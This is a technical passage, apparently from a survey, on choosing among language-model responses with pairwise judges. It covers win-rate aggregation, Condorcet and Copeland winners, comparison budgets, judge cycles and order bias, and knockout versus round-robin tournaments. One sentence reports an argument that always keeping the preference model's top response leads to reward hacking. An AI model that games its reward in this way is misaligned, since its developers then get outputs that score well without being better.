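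Larger groups could make this worse, since each extra response is another chance to produce something the judge overrates. Hosseini and colleagues did not see such a decline on the summarization task, where the win rate under the separate judge rose steadily from 62.9% with one response to 73.5% with 64. This is only partly reassuring, because both judges are language models and may share some biases.

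The mean win rate also depends on which other responses are in the group. With only A and B, A leads by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding D leaves A at 0.55 but raises B to 0.675, so one weak response reverses the ranking even though the comparison between A and B hasn't changed. Near-duplicates of a response give comparisons against it more weight in the mean. If the group contains A, B and five copies of D, B's mean win rate is 0.825.

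The Copeland score keeps A in first place in all of these groups, but Dudík and colleagues show that duplicates can change the Copeland winner too. In the cyclic example, A, B and C tie with two wins each. If the model produces A twice, C beats both copies and D, and becomes the sole winner with three wins. The von Neumann winner avoids this problem because the copies share A's probability. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent's responses to a prompt become more alike as it improves, so the problem is likely to grow during training.

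*S-SPPO* (2026) deals with part of this by pulling the verdict on two similar responses towards a tie. For a preference P and a similarity S between 0 and 1, the adjusted preference is

1/2 + (1 − S)(P − 1/2).

A preference of 0.80 between two responses with a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.53. This stops the judge from magnifying a trivial difference between near-copies, but each copy still counts as a separate opponent for every other response.

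Whether that extra weight is a fault depends on the use. In best-of-n selection, the user sees only the chosen response and gains nothing from knowing by how much it beat the others. In reinforcement learning, the target is the win rate against what the model currently produces, so each response should count in proportion to how often the model produces it. In either case, a developer could make fewer calls by judging only one response from each group of near-duplicates, but in reinforcement learning they would then have to weight each verdict by the size of the group to estimate the same target.

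## Cycles and judge errors: when comparisons can safely be skipped

Skipping a comparison means inferring its result from others. If A beat B and B beat C, a developer who doesn't compare A with C assumes that A would win. That assumption is wrong if the judge's preferences form a cycle, so that it prefers C to A. It may also be wrong if the judge made a mistake on one of the first two pairs. Judging those pairs again can average out random mistakes, but the developer can detect a cycle only by comparing A with C.

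### A judge that makes no mistakes

If the judge's verdict on each pair is fixed and the verdicts contain no cycle, N−1 comparisons are enough to find the best response. No method can use fewer, because each of the other N−1 responses has to lose at least once. Ranking all N responses takes about N log₂ N comparisons. For eight responses, merge sort needs at most 17, compared with 28 for a round-robin.

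If cycles are possible, finding a Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other) still takes fewer than 2N comparisons. A knockout first reduces the group to one candidate. A Condorcet winner cannot lose a match, so if the group has one, it is that candidate. The developer then compares the candidate with every response it has not yet met. If it loses any of these comparisons, the group has no Condorcet winner. In a balanced knockout the candidate has already met log₂ N opponents, so the total is

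(N − 1) + (N − 1 − log₂ N) = 2N − log₂ N − 2,

with the logarithm rounded down if N is not a power of two. No method can guarantee an answer with fewer. This result often goes under the name of Procaccia, who published it in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (2008), but Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, traces it to a 1997 paper by Balasubramanian and colleagues.

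Finding the Copeland winner, the response that beats the most opponents, can require every comparison. Dey proves this using a group in which every response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so all of them tie for first place. Suppose a method skips the comparison between U and V, which U would have won. If the method leaves U out of the winners, it is wrong. If it includes U, it would be wrong in a second group that differs only in that V beats U, because it cannot distinguish the two groups without the skipped comparison.

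| Goal | Cycles possible? | Comparisons, at worst | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | No | N − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Full order (merge sort) | No | about N log₂ N | 17 | 321 |
| Condorcet winner, or proof that none exists | Yes | 2N − log₂ N − 2 | 11 | 120 |
| Copeland winner | Yes | N(N−1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |

Dey's worst case is extreme. If the cycles involve only a few top responses, and these all beat every response below them, the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than N.

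These results apply most directly to a trained classifier, which gives the same output every time for the same pair. In the 73.8% of Hosseini and colleagues' groups where the response with the highest mean win rate was also the Condorcet winner, a developer could have found it with 120 comparisons instead of 2,016. The search also shows when a group has no Condorcet winner, so a developer could complete the round-robin for those groups alone, for an average of at most about 620 comparisons per group.

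### A judge that makes random mistakes

When verdicts are partly random, no finite number of comparisons is certain to find the best response. The theoretical goal is therefore to return a response that is probably near-best. A response is near-best if it beats the best one with probability at least 1/2 − ε, and δ is the acceptable chance of returning one that is not.

Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, show that a knockout can meet both tolerances with a number of comparisons of order

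(N/ε²) × log(1/δ).

Their method judges each pair many times, and more often in later rounds, when fewer pairs remain. A lower bound they derive from 1994 work by Feige and colleagues shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee has three conditions. Repeated verdicts on a pair must be independent. Preferences must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that when i beats j and j beats k, i beats k by at least the larger of those two margins. They must also satisfy a "triangle inequality", which means that i beats k by at most the sum of the two margins. With no restriction on the probabilities, the number of comparisons goes back to order N².

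The result shows how the number of comparisons grows, but it is not a practical budget. Doubling the group size doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it, and halving ε quadruples it. A round-robin of eight responses takes 28 comparisons. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the method's limits allow nearly 49,000 for the same group, though it stops early on pairs with a clear winner.

Besides reducing the number of comparisons, strong stochastic transitivity prevents a response that loses badly to another from counting as near-best. In the earlier example without a cycle, A beat B, C and D with probability 0.55 each, while B beat D with probability 0.90. D beats A 45% of the time, so with ε = 0.05 it counts as near-best, even though it usually loses to B. Under strong stochastic transitivity, A's margin over D would have to be at least as large as B's.

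Real judges satisfy strong stochastic transitivity much less often than they avoid cycles. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. Of 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) formed a cycle, but the condition held only 80% of the time.

### What averaging over opponents gains

In a round-robin among N responses, each response's win rate averages N−1 verdicts. This cuts the standard error from 0.5 for a single close comparison to 0.19 in a group of eight. In such a group, a response with a 70% chance of beating each opponent has a 30% chance of losing any one comparison, but only a 13% chance of losing most of its seven.

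Averaging helps less in picking a winner than these figures suggest, because every other response also gets more chances to win by luck. Suppose the best response beats each of the others with probability 0.7, and the others are equally good. With four responses, a knockout returns the best one 49% of the time. A round-robin that breaks ties at random has the same success rate but makes twice as many comparisons. With eight responses, the round-robin returns the best one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the knockout, but makes four times as many comparisons.

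If repeated verdicts are independent, it is better to use extra comparisons to repeat knockout matches than to run a round-robin. Judging each match three times and taking the majority verdict raises the best response's chance of winning a match from 70% to 78%. Its chance of winning the tournament rises to 48%, with 21 comparisons instead of the round-robin's 28. Falahatgar and colleagues' method uses this idea. Repeating matches helps much less in reinforcement learning, where the responses that lose early also need accurate grades.

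### A judge that repeats its mistakes

Repeating a match doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study the extreme case, in which the judge can compare each pair only once. They assume that each verdict is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ and that mistakes on different pairs are independent.

No method can reliably recover the exact order of a large group under these conditions, because the only direct evidence on two neighbouring items is one unreliable verdict. The order that contradicts the fewest verdicts is still close to the true one. With high probability, every item is within order log N places of its true position, and the average error does not grow with N. Braverman and Mossel show that order N log N comparisons are enough for the same guarantee. A developer can therefore skip most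 comparisons in a large group and still get a good ranking, even if repeating them doesn't help. The constants grow steeply as γ shrinks, so the guarantee is weak for a group of eight or sixteen.

Real judges can be close to this extreme. Denney and DiGiuseppe sent JEV 1,000 exact repeats of earlier comparisons, and it made the same choice in 98.0% of them. On pairs that experts had judged, it agreed with the experts only 79.6% of the time, and repeating the calls could correct very few of those disagreements.

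Some judges give different verdicts on the same close pair, as Yagubyan's repeated comparisons showed. Taking the majority of several calls makes the verdict steadier, but it converges on the response the judge picks most often, even if that response is worse. If the judge picks the worse of two responses 80% of the time, the majority of three calls picks it about 90% of the time.

A round-robin partly avoids this problem because it averages verdicts on each response from different pairs. Averaging works only if the mistakes on those pairs are independent, so it cannot remove a bias towards one style of response. A different judge may not share that bias. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are.

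### How often judges produce cycles

Reported cycle rates depend on which triples researchers count. A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces a cycle in 25% of all triples. Some researchers count only the triples in which A has beaten B and B has beaten C, and check whether A also beats C. The coin-flipping judge produces a cycle in 50% of those.

Tripathi and colleagues used the second method on two public sets of responses and found that Llama 3 8B was intransitive in 10.8% of cases. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, also excludes triples that the first two verdicts settle. It reports intransitivity rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. JEV's 0.8% is a share of all triples, so the gap between it and these rates is smaller than it looks. Guan and Du found that 89% to 98% of triples were transitive, which is in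 the same broad range.

Random mistakes alone could produce rates like these. If a judge's underlying preferences contain no cycles and it gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others, then a fraction p(1 − p) of its triples will be cycles. That is 9% when p is 0.9 and 16% when p is 0.8.

Measurements on trained joint-input classifiers are scarcer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that PairRanker-type models can represent cycles, but that does not mean they often produce them. The 73.8% from Hosseini and colleagues is useful evidence about cycles at the top of the ranking, because a group of 64 would almost never have a Condorcet winner if the verdicts were random. It is weaker evidence about cycles lower in the ranking, which matter for reinforcement learning.

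A developer can measure the rate directly. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that counts the cycles in a round-robin from the number of wins w_i of each response:

cycles = N(N−1)(N−2)/6 − (sum of w_i(w_i − 1)/2 over all responses).

For example, eight responses with 6, 6, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins contain exactly one cycle, among the top three. A developer can estimate the share of triples that form cycles without running a full round-robin. If they compare a random 40% of pairs, about 6% of triples will have all three verdicts, and the share of cycles among those is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

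### Cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study, although its judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now old. The researchers used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with answers from many chat models, and chose triples of models that were close or far apart in quality. The judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

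An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie, and both true cycles and ties that did not fit an order counted as inconsistent. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, a tie between A and C is inconsistent. By this definition, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap. Without the tie rule, the rates fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for both judges.

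Most of the inconsistency was linked to order bias. In the closest triple, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on all three pairs stayed the same for 217 instructions when the answers were swapped, and they were inconsistent for only one of those instructions. The other 67 inconsistent cases came from the 588 instructions where at least one preference changed with the order. Judging in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency by 17% to 44%.

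Asking the judge to reason first raised the number of instructions with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with inconsistent preferences from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist instead reduced the inconsistent cases only slightly, to 64. Prompting therefore did little to solve the problem, and *ELSPR* (2025) proposes filtering inconsistent preferences out of the data used to train judges.

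### How the choice of baseline changes a ranking

Xu and colleagues also tested leaderboards that compare models with one baseline instead of with each other. They used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two rankings.

Cycles between whole models cannot explain this, because averaging over 805 instructions had removed them. Even so, no single set of scores could reproduce the averaged win rates. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Equal scores for the first two would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Deviations of this size can reorder models that are nearly tied.

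A round-robin among the 20 models, summarized by Bradley–Terry scores, matched Chatbot Arena's human-vote rankings better than comparing each model with the usual fixed baseline. The Spearman rank correlation was 85.4% for the round-robin and 81.4% for the fixed baseline. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 96.4% and 95.0%. The round-robin's gain is modest and much smaller than that from the length correction, which requires no extra comparisons.

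Xu and colleagues recovered almost all of it with a method that needs fewer comparisons, modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments. The method first pairs a new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a rating. It then estimates the new model's score, pairs the new model with the closest-rated opponent it has not yet faced, and updates the scores, repeating this for about log₂ M pairings when M models have ratings. Ranking the 20 models this way takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and the correlation with human votes is nearly identical.

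These savings may not carry over to choosing among responses to one prompt. Each pairing on the leaderboard covers 805 instructions, so its result is quite reliable. But a pairing of two responses depends on only one or two judge calls, and an early mistake could match a response with the wrong opponents.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, tested sorting in that harder setting. Their method, PAIRS, ranks texts by merge sort, which assumes that preferences are transitive. A second version keeps several possible rankings when the judge is uncertain and chooses the one that is most probable overall. On groups of 16 news summaries, the first version matched human ratings as well as Elo scores did, with only about 30% of the comparisons. When PAIRS averaged both orders of each pair, it generally did better than Elo scores or win rates computed from all 240 ordered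 comparisons.

Keeping several orders open helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the weaker judges, more than it helped GPT-4-Turbo. On the coherence of summaries, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.42 but left GPT-4-Turbo's at 0.53. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4-Turbo's better transitivity. Their evidence for a judge's transitivity is indirect, because they measured how much the results varied between runs with different random seeds, and both cycles and random mistakes cause such variation.

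### Real preferences or noise?

Cycles can reflect what people actually want. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response wins on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. If accuracy ranks the responses A, B, C, clarity ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found that such cycles were widespread among language models when it combined measures of accuracy and efficiency in this way. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that giving each response a single score can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles.

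People also differ in what they value. Yan and colleagues distinguish real disagreement between assessors from mistakes due to distraction or poor training, and point out that better training reduces only the mistakes. They assume strong stochastic transitivity because earlier studies found the judgments of dedicated assessors to be very nearly transitive.

The simplest way to test whether an automated judge's cycle is an error is to run the same triple again. If the judge has a consistent order and gets each pair right 80% of the time, a cycle that appears once has an 11% chance of appearing again in the same direction. A cycle in the judge's actual preferences would usually return. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies a more formal version of this test to ten Llama models, checking whether their majority choices are free of cycles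 and whether their answers could come from switching between several transitive orders. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct gave substantial evidence against both possibilities.

The size of the margins provides another check. *Beyond Arrow* gives each cycle a "buffer", based on the smallest score gap that supports any of its three results. A slight change in the scores could remove a cycle with a small buffer. The equivalent for a preference model would be a cycle of 51% preferences. Ignoring it would do almost no harm, since any order of the three responses contradicts the judge by only a point or two.

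How the cycle rate changes with group size is weaker evidence. Pokharel and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant as they included more items, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores predicts a steep fall. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, which preserves the mix of close and distant pairs, so the rate would stay constant whether the cycles were real or noise.

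Repeating a comparison can't distinguish a real cycle from a persistent judge error, since both recur every time. To tell them apart, a developer needs a different judge, a reworded prompt or human labels. The distinction matters for the quality of the final choice, but not for the decision to skip comparisons, because the judge's cycles affect a knockout or a sort whatever their cause.

A low cycle rate makes skipping comparisons safer, but it does not make the judge more accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, and N−1 comparisons are enough to find the response it ranks first. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Yet once they averaged the two orders and dropped the tie rule, it produced cycles on fewer than 2%. They suspect that other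 fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, were determining its verdicts.

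## Knockout tournaments for choosing one response

A knockout tournament picks one of N responses with N−1 comparisons, the fewest that any method can use. A single loss eliminates a response, so one wrong verdict can remove the best one. How much this matters depends on the judge's accuracy and on how many good responses the group contains.

### The bracket and the running champion

The developer shuffles the responses and splits them into pairs. The judge compares each pair, the losers drop out, and the winners form new pairs until one response is left. If a round has an odd number of responses, one of them advances without a match. Every match must have a winner, so the developer needs a rule for ties. Guan and Du, for instance, choose at random when the judge compares a pair in both orders and its verdicts disagree.

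The rule that Jiang and colleagues gave for running PairRanker with less compute is a single pass through the responses. The first response starts as champion, each of the others challenges the current champion in turn, and the winner stays on. This also takes N−1 comparisons, but they must run one after another, so eight responses need seven rounds instead of the three in a bracket. The single pass also treats responses less evenly. To be chosen from eight, the first response must win seven matches and the last only one, while any response in a bracket must win three.

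In *SLiC-HF*, an early use of brackets in training language models, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post and ran them through a bracket judged by a joint-input model with 11 billion parameters. Each match had a winner and a loser, so the seven calls also produced seven preference pairs for training. A pointwise scorer of the same size, trained on the same human choices, agreed with people on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 73.2% for the joint-input model.

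A summarizer fine-tuned on the bracket winners beat human-written reference summaries 65.4% of the time, and one fine-tuned on the scorer's favorites did so 63.2% of the time. But the joint-input model also judged this test, which favors the bracket. Human raters, who are more independent, preferred a summarizer trained on the bracket's pairs to an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning 66% of the time. They preferred one trained on the scorer's pairs to that model 56% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

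Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that always keeping the top-ranked response trusts the preference model too much and leads to reward hacking. Their method instead keeps each response with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, so it sometimes keeps weaker responses. The objection applies equally to knockout tournaments and round-robins, since both try to find the response the preference model ranks highest.

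When responses end in a short answer, as in mathematics, a developer can skip even more comparisons. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, pair only solutions whose final answers differ, and stop once all the survivors agree. Their judge reasons in writing, then labels each solution correct or incorrect. If it labels both incorrect, both drop out. To build training data, they ran 343,000 tournaments of 24 solutions each, using 2.2 million comparisons in total, or about 6.4 per tournament, compared with 23 in an ordinary knockout. Essays and travel plans have no final answer to compare, so this saving is not available for the tasks that most need a preference model.

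### How the draw changes the winner

In the earlier four-response example without a cycle, A beat each of the others with probability 0.55. B beat C with probability 0.80 and D with 0.90, and C beat D with 0.60. Suppose that the judge samples its verdicts with these probabilities. A has to win two matches at 0.55 each, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.55² = 0.3025 whatever the draw. B's chance depends on its first opponent. If it meets A first, it has to win that match and then beat C or D:

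0.45 × (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.378.

| First-round matches | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0.303 | 0.378 | 0.203 | 0.117 |
| A–C and B–D | 0.303 | 0.547 | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| A–D and B–C | 0.303 | 0.522 | 0.104 | 0.072 |

With a random draw, B wins the knockout 48.2% of the time. In a group this small, a round-robin that breaks ties at random returns B only slightly more often (48.5% of the time) but takes six comparisons instead of three.

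If the judge instead always returns the more likely verdict, A wins every match and therefore every draw. In the cyclic version of the example, where C beats A, the draw decides the winner, because whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If C meets D, A eliminates B in the other match and loses to C in the final. If B meets D, C eliminates A and then loses to B. A developer who ran the bracket once would get a winner but could not tell from the results that the preferences were cyclic.

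### How likely the best response is to survive

Suppose the best response beats every opponent with probability q. In a bracket of N responses, where N is a power of two, it has to win log₂ N matches in a row, so it survives with probability

q^(log₂ N).

For q = 0.85 and eight responses, the best response wins the tournament with probability 0.85³ = 0.61. Doubling the number of responses adds only one match that the best response must win, so this probability falls slowly, to 0.52 with 16 responses and 0.38 with 64.

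Taking the majority of five independent votes in each match raises the best response's chance of winning a match from 85% to 97%, and its chance of winning all three rounds to 92%. But seven matches with five votes each take 35 comparisons, more than the 28 of a round-robin. The table gives other ways of using comparisons on eight responses, assuming q is 0.85, the seven responses other than the best are equally good, and all verdicts are independent.

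| Method | Comparisons | Chance of returning the best |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, random order | 7 | 0.52 |
| Knockout | 7 | 0.61 |
| Two knockouts with different draws, then a deciding match | at most 15 | 0.78 |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 21 | 0.83 |
| Round-robin | 28 | about 0.76 |
| Knockout, five votes per match | 35 | 0.92 |

The single pass does worse than the bracket because its result depends heavily on the order of the responses. The best response survives 85% of the time if it comes last, but only 32% if it comes first or second.

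Running a second bracket is a good use of extra comparisons. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments of 32 players whose true strengths were known. Playing three games per match instead of one tripled the number of games but reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs of players by less than 8%. Two brackets with different draws reduced it further with fewer games. This measure covers the whole ranking, because losers played on for the lower places, but two brackets also did better when only the quality of the winner was considered.

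### Repeated votes in practice

Real judges gain much less from extra votes than the table suggests. Guan and Du ran knockouts over eight candidates with a judge asked a general question about which solution was better. Across four benchmarks with correct answers and candidates from two models, using five votes per match instead of one raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

Replacing the five identical questions with five different ones, on aspects such as logical soundness, factual accuracy and calculation mistakes, took the same number of calls and gained 2.7 to 16 points over a single vote. For solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 66.7% with one general vote, 69.3% with five general votes, and 82.7% with one vote on each of five aspects. A judge given the same question five times probably repeats many of its mistakes,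 while different questions direct it to different parts of the solutions.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes joint-input judges trained to reason at length before each verdict, and repeated votes improved their accuracy only slightly too. In knockouts over 32 candidates, using five votes per match instead of one raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 66.8% to 68.2% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 77.4% to 79.7% for the 32-billion-parameter judge. This required 155 calls per question instead of 31. The larger judge with one vote was far more accurate than the smaller one with five, so a developer with extra compute may do better to use it on a stronger judge.

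### When a larger bracket is guaranteed to help

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout can come as close as desired to certain success on a problem if two assumptions hold:

- The model that writes the candidates produces a correct one with some probability p_gen above zero.
- In every possible pairing of a correct candidate with an incorrect one, the judge picks the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above 0.5.

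With N candidates and K independent votes per match,

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

The term (1 − p_gen)^N is the chance that no candidate is correct. The rest of the formula is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses to an incorrect one during the tournament. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct and the judge is right 70% of the time. With 16 candidates and 55 votes per match, the chance of failure is at most 7.7%, and the tournament takes 825 judge calls.

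Adding candidates also works when the number of votes stays fixed, even at one. Let p be the chance that a candidate in a given round is correct, and q the chance that the judge gets a match between a correct and an incorrect candidate right. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates were, or if one was and the judge picked it. The chance for the next round is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

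This is larger than p whenever q is above 0.5. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, the winner is correct 43% of the time with 8 candidates, 53% with 16 and 72% with 64. The probability of a wrong winner falls more slowly this way, as a power of N instead of exponentially.

By the same formula, a knockout can also lower accuracy. If q is 0.4, a model that is right 45% of the time with a single response is right only 19% of the time after a knockout over 64 candidates.

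The assumption about the judge is strict because it must hold for every pairing. Suppose that B is the only correct response in the four-response example, and that the judge prefers B to C and D by wide margins but prefers A to B 55% of the time. Adding votes then makes the result worse, because A beats B more reliably and its chance of winning the tournament rises from 30% towards certainty.

Chen and colleagues offer a second method for such cases, called a league, which compares each candidate with K randomly chosen opponents and returns the one with the highest average win rate. It requires only that some correct candidates have average win rates higher than every incorrect candidate's by a margin Δ, so B would win. But if A is the only correct response, the league fails because B has the higher average, while the knockout's assumption holds with p_comp = 0.55. These two cases show that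 neither assumption implies the other.

The league's guarantee is also of little use for small groups. The upper bound on its failure rate includes the term 2N × e^(−(N−1)Δ²/8). With 16 candidates, this term is above 1 even if Δ is 1, the largest possible margin, so the bound doesn't exclude any failure rate.

Chen and colleagues tested the knockout on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the solutions and judged them, with four votes per match. Accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. It stayed well below 100% because many questions do not satisfy the assumptions. On only the questions that seemed to satisfy the assumptions in an earlier run, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%.

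Majority voting returns the most common answer and needs no judge. The knockout with eight candidates was more accurate than majority voting with 64, and it made 36 model calls, including those that wrote the solutions, compared with 64 for majority voting. On another benchmark, all the models improved with more candidates on engineering questions, but Qwen2.5 and the mixture improved less on philosophy. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare two chains of reasoning but cannot supply facts it lacks.

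### Why a bad draw is often harmless

The survival formula applies to a single response, but a question may have several correct candidates. If one loses early, another can still win, and when two meet, one of them must advance. Suppose the judge gets 85% of matches between correct and incorrect candidates right. In a randomly drawn bracket of eight, the winner is correct 61% of the time with one correct candidate, 82% with two, and 96% with four.

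In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the 32-billion-parameter judge picked the correct one from pairs of GPQA answers 67.4% of the time. At that accuracy, a lone correct candidate would win all five rounds of a 32-candidate knockout only 14% of the time. The knockout still returned a correct answer to 61.1% of the questions, presumably because the 32 candidates often included many correct ones.

Guan and Du tested the effect of the draw by redrawing every bracket at random five times. For GPT-5.2's solutions, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on AIME and from 68.7% to 71.3% on a task that requires giving a legal chess move. They describe this variation as small compared with the differences between methods, and explain that most problems had several correct candidates.

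That description fits less well for problems from HMMT, a harder mathematics competition. There the draw changed accuracy by 4.3 points for both models' solutions. The knockout beat a method that judged each solution separately by 4.3 points for one model and 3.2 for the other. With only 93 problems, 4.3 points is four problems, so neither the knockout's lead nor the effect of the draw is well measured.

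Extra correct candidates help least on hard questions, where the model rarely finds the answer and may produce no correct candidates at all. The table breaks down Guan and Du's results for knockouts over 16 of GPT-5.2's solutions. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields.

| Benchmark | Problems with a correct candidate | Share of those on which the knockout missed it |
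|---|---|---|
| AIME | 87% | 2% |
| HMMT | 43% | 3% |
| Legal chess moves | 81% | 11% |
| HLE | 28% | 45% |

When one candidate was correct and the other incorrect, the judge chose the correct one in 78.4% of HLE matches and 82.9% of HMMT matches. That gap seems too small to explain the difference between 45% and 3%. A more likely explanation is that an HMMT problem GPT-5.2 could solve at all usually had many correct solutions among the 16, while an HLE question often had only one or two. At 78.4% per match, a lone correct candidate would win all four rounds only 38% of the time.

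A larger number of correct candidates also doesn't help if the judge consistently prefers one particular wrong answer, because they all lose to it and it wins under any draw. In tasks without a correct answer, such as writing an essay, a bad draw may eliminate the best candidate, but the loss is small if the winner is nearly as good.

### Seeding the bracket

A developer who roughly knows which responses are strong can keep those responses apart in the early rounds. In the four-response example, placing A and B in opposite halves of the bracket raises B's chance of winning from 0.378 to at least 0.522. A pointwise scorer could supply the rough ranking with N extra calls.

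The benefit depends on how good that ranking is. In simulations by Sziklai and colleagues, seeding by the players' true strengths improved the results by up to 10%. When they added realistic errors, based on how far chess players' tournament results depart from their ratings, the improvement fell to at most 3%. If a pointwise scorer could rank the responses nearly perfectly, there would be little reason to run the tournament. Seeding matters more when a bracket supplies rewards for training, because the losing responses also need to be ranked fairly.

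### Knockout and round-robin compared

Three of these works report results for a full round-robin alongside a knockout or single pass, using the same judge and the same candidates:

| Judge and task | Measure | N−1 comparisons | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRanker, news summaries | ROUGE-1 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| PairRanker, sentences from given words | CIDEr | 15.93 | 15.86 |
| Reward reasoning model, 7B, mathematics | accuracy | 88.2% | 88.5% |
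| Reward reasoning model, 32B, mathematics | accuracy | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Five aspects, GPT-5-mini, legal chess moves | accuracy | 70.0% | 75.7% |

The PairRanker results come from the appendix of *LLM-BLENDER*, where Jiang and colleagues used the single pass. ROUGE-1 and CIDEr measure overlap with reference texts. Without any selection, the summaries scored 44.56, so the single pass achieved 96% of the round-robin's improvement. For 15 candidates, it needs 14 comparisons instead of 105. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons by running several passes or by filling in only part of the round-robin's table. Running several passes worked better when there were few comparisons, but the partial table worked better as the number grew. They concluded that the single pass is usually more efficient.

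The mathematics tests in *Reward Reasoning Model* used groups of eight candidates. The round-robin converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and returned the highest-rated response. Its accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the knockout's with one vote per pair, and 0.1 points higher with eight. A knockout with eight votes per match took 56 calls and scored slightly higher than a round-robin with one vote per pair, which took 28. Accuracy near 90% suggests that most groups contained many correct solutions, so these tests are probably a poor guide to harder problems.

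The chess result from Guan and Du is the clearest evidence that a knockout can be substantially less accurate than a round-robin. The task was to complete the last move of a partial game with a legal destination square. A single solution from GPT-5.2 was correct 57.3% of the time, and a perfect judge choosing from eight solutions would have reached 80%. The knockout achieved 56% of that possible improvement, and the round-robin, which returned the candidate that won the most matches, achieved 81%, a difference of 17 problems out of 300. Each match was judged on five aspects in both orders, so the round-robin took 280 calls per problem and the knockout took 70.

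Guan and Du conclude that single elimination captures most of the signal in the full set of comparisons. That is a fair description of the total, but a developer who can run 280 calls would probably want to get those 17 problems right.

They also tried two formats between these extremes. Double elimination, where a candidate leaves only after its second loss, takes 14 or 15 matches for eight candidates and reached 72.3% on legal moves. A Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records for three rounds, takes 12 matches and reached 70.3%. When the task was to find the best move instead of a legal one, double elimination did better than the knockout with Gemini 3.1 Pro's candidates but worse with GPT-5.2's. On this evidence, neither format is clearly worth the extra matches.

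Liu and colleagues did not test PairJudge RM with a round-robin, and left other tournament formats to future work. Their results do show that a bracket with a reasoning judge can do better than pointwise scorers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the bracket averaged 73.0% across three models and groups of 16 to 64 solutions, compared with 66.3% for the best scorer and 69.4% for majority voting. Its lead over majority voting shrank to 1.1 points on harder olympiad problems. The bracket also gained more from larger groups. Increasing the group from 16 to 64 Llama 3.1 8B solutions raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 61.0% to 65.6%, while none of the scorers improved by more than about a point.

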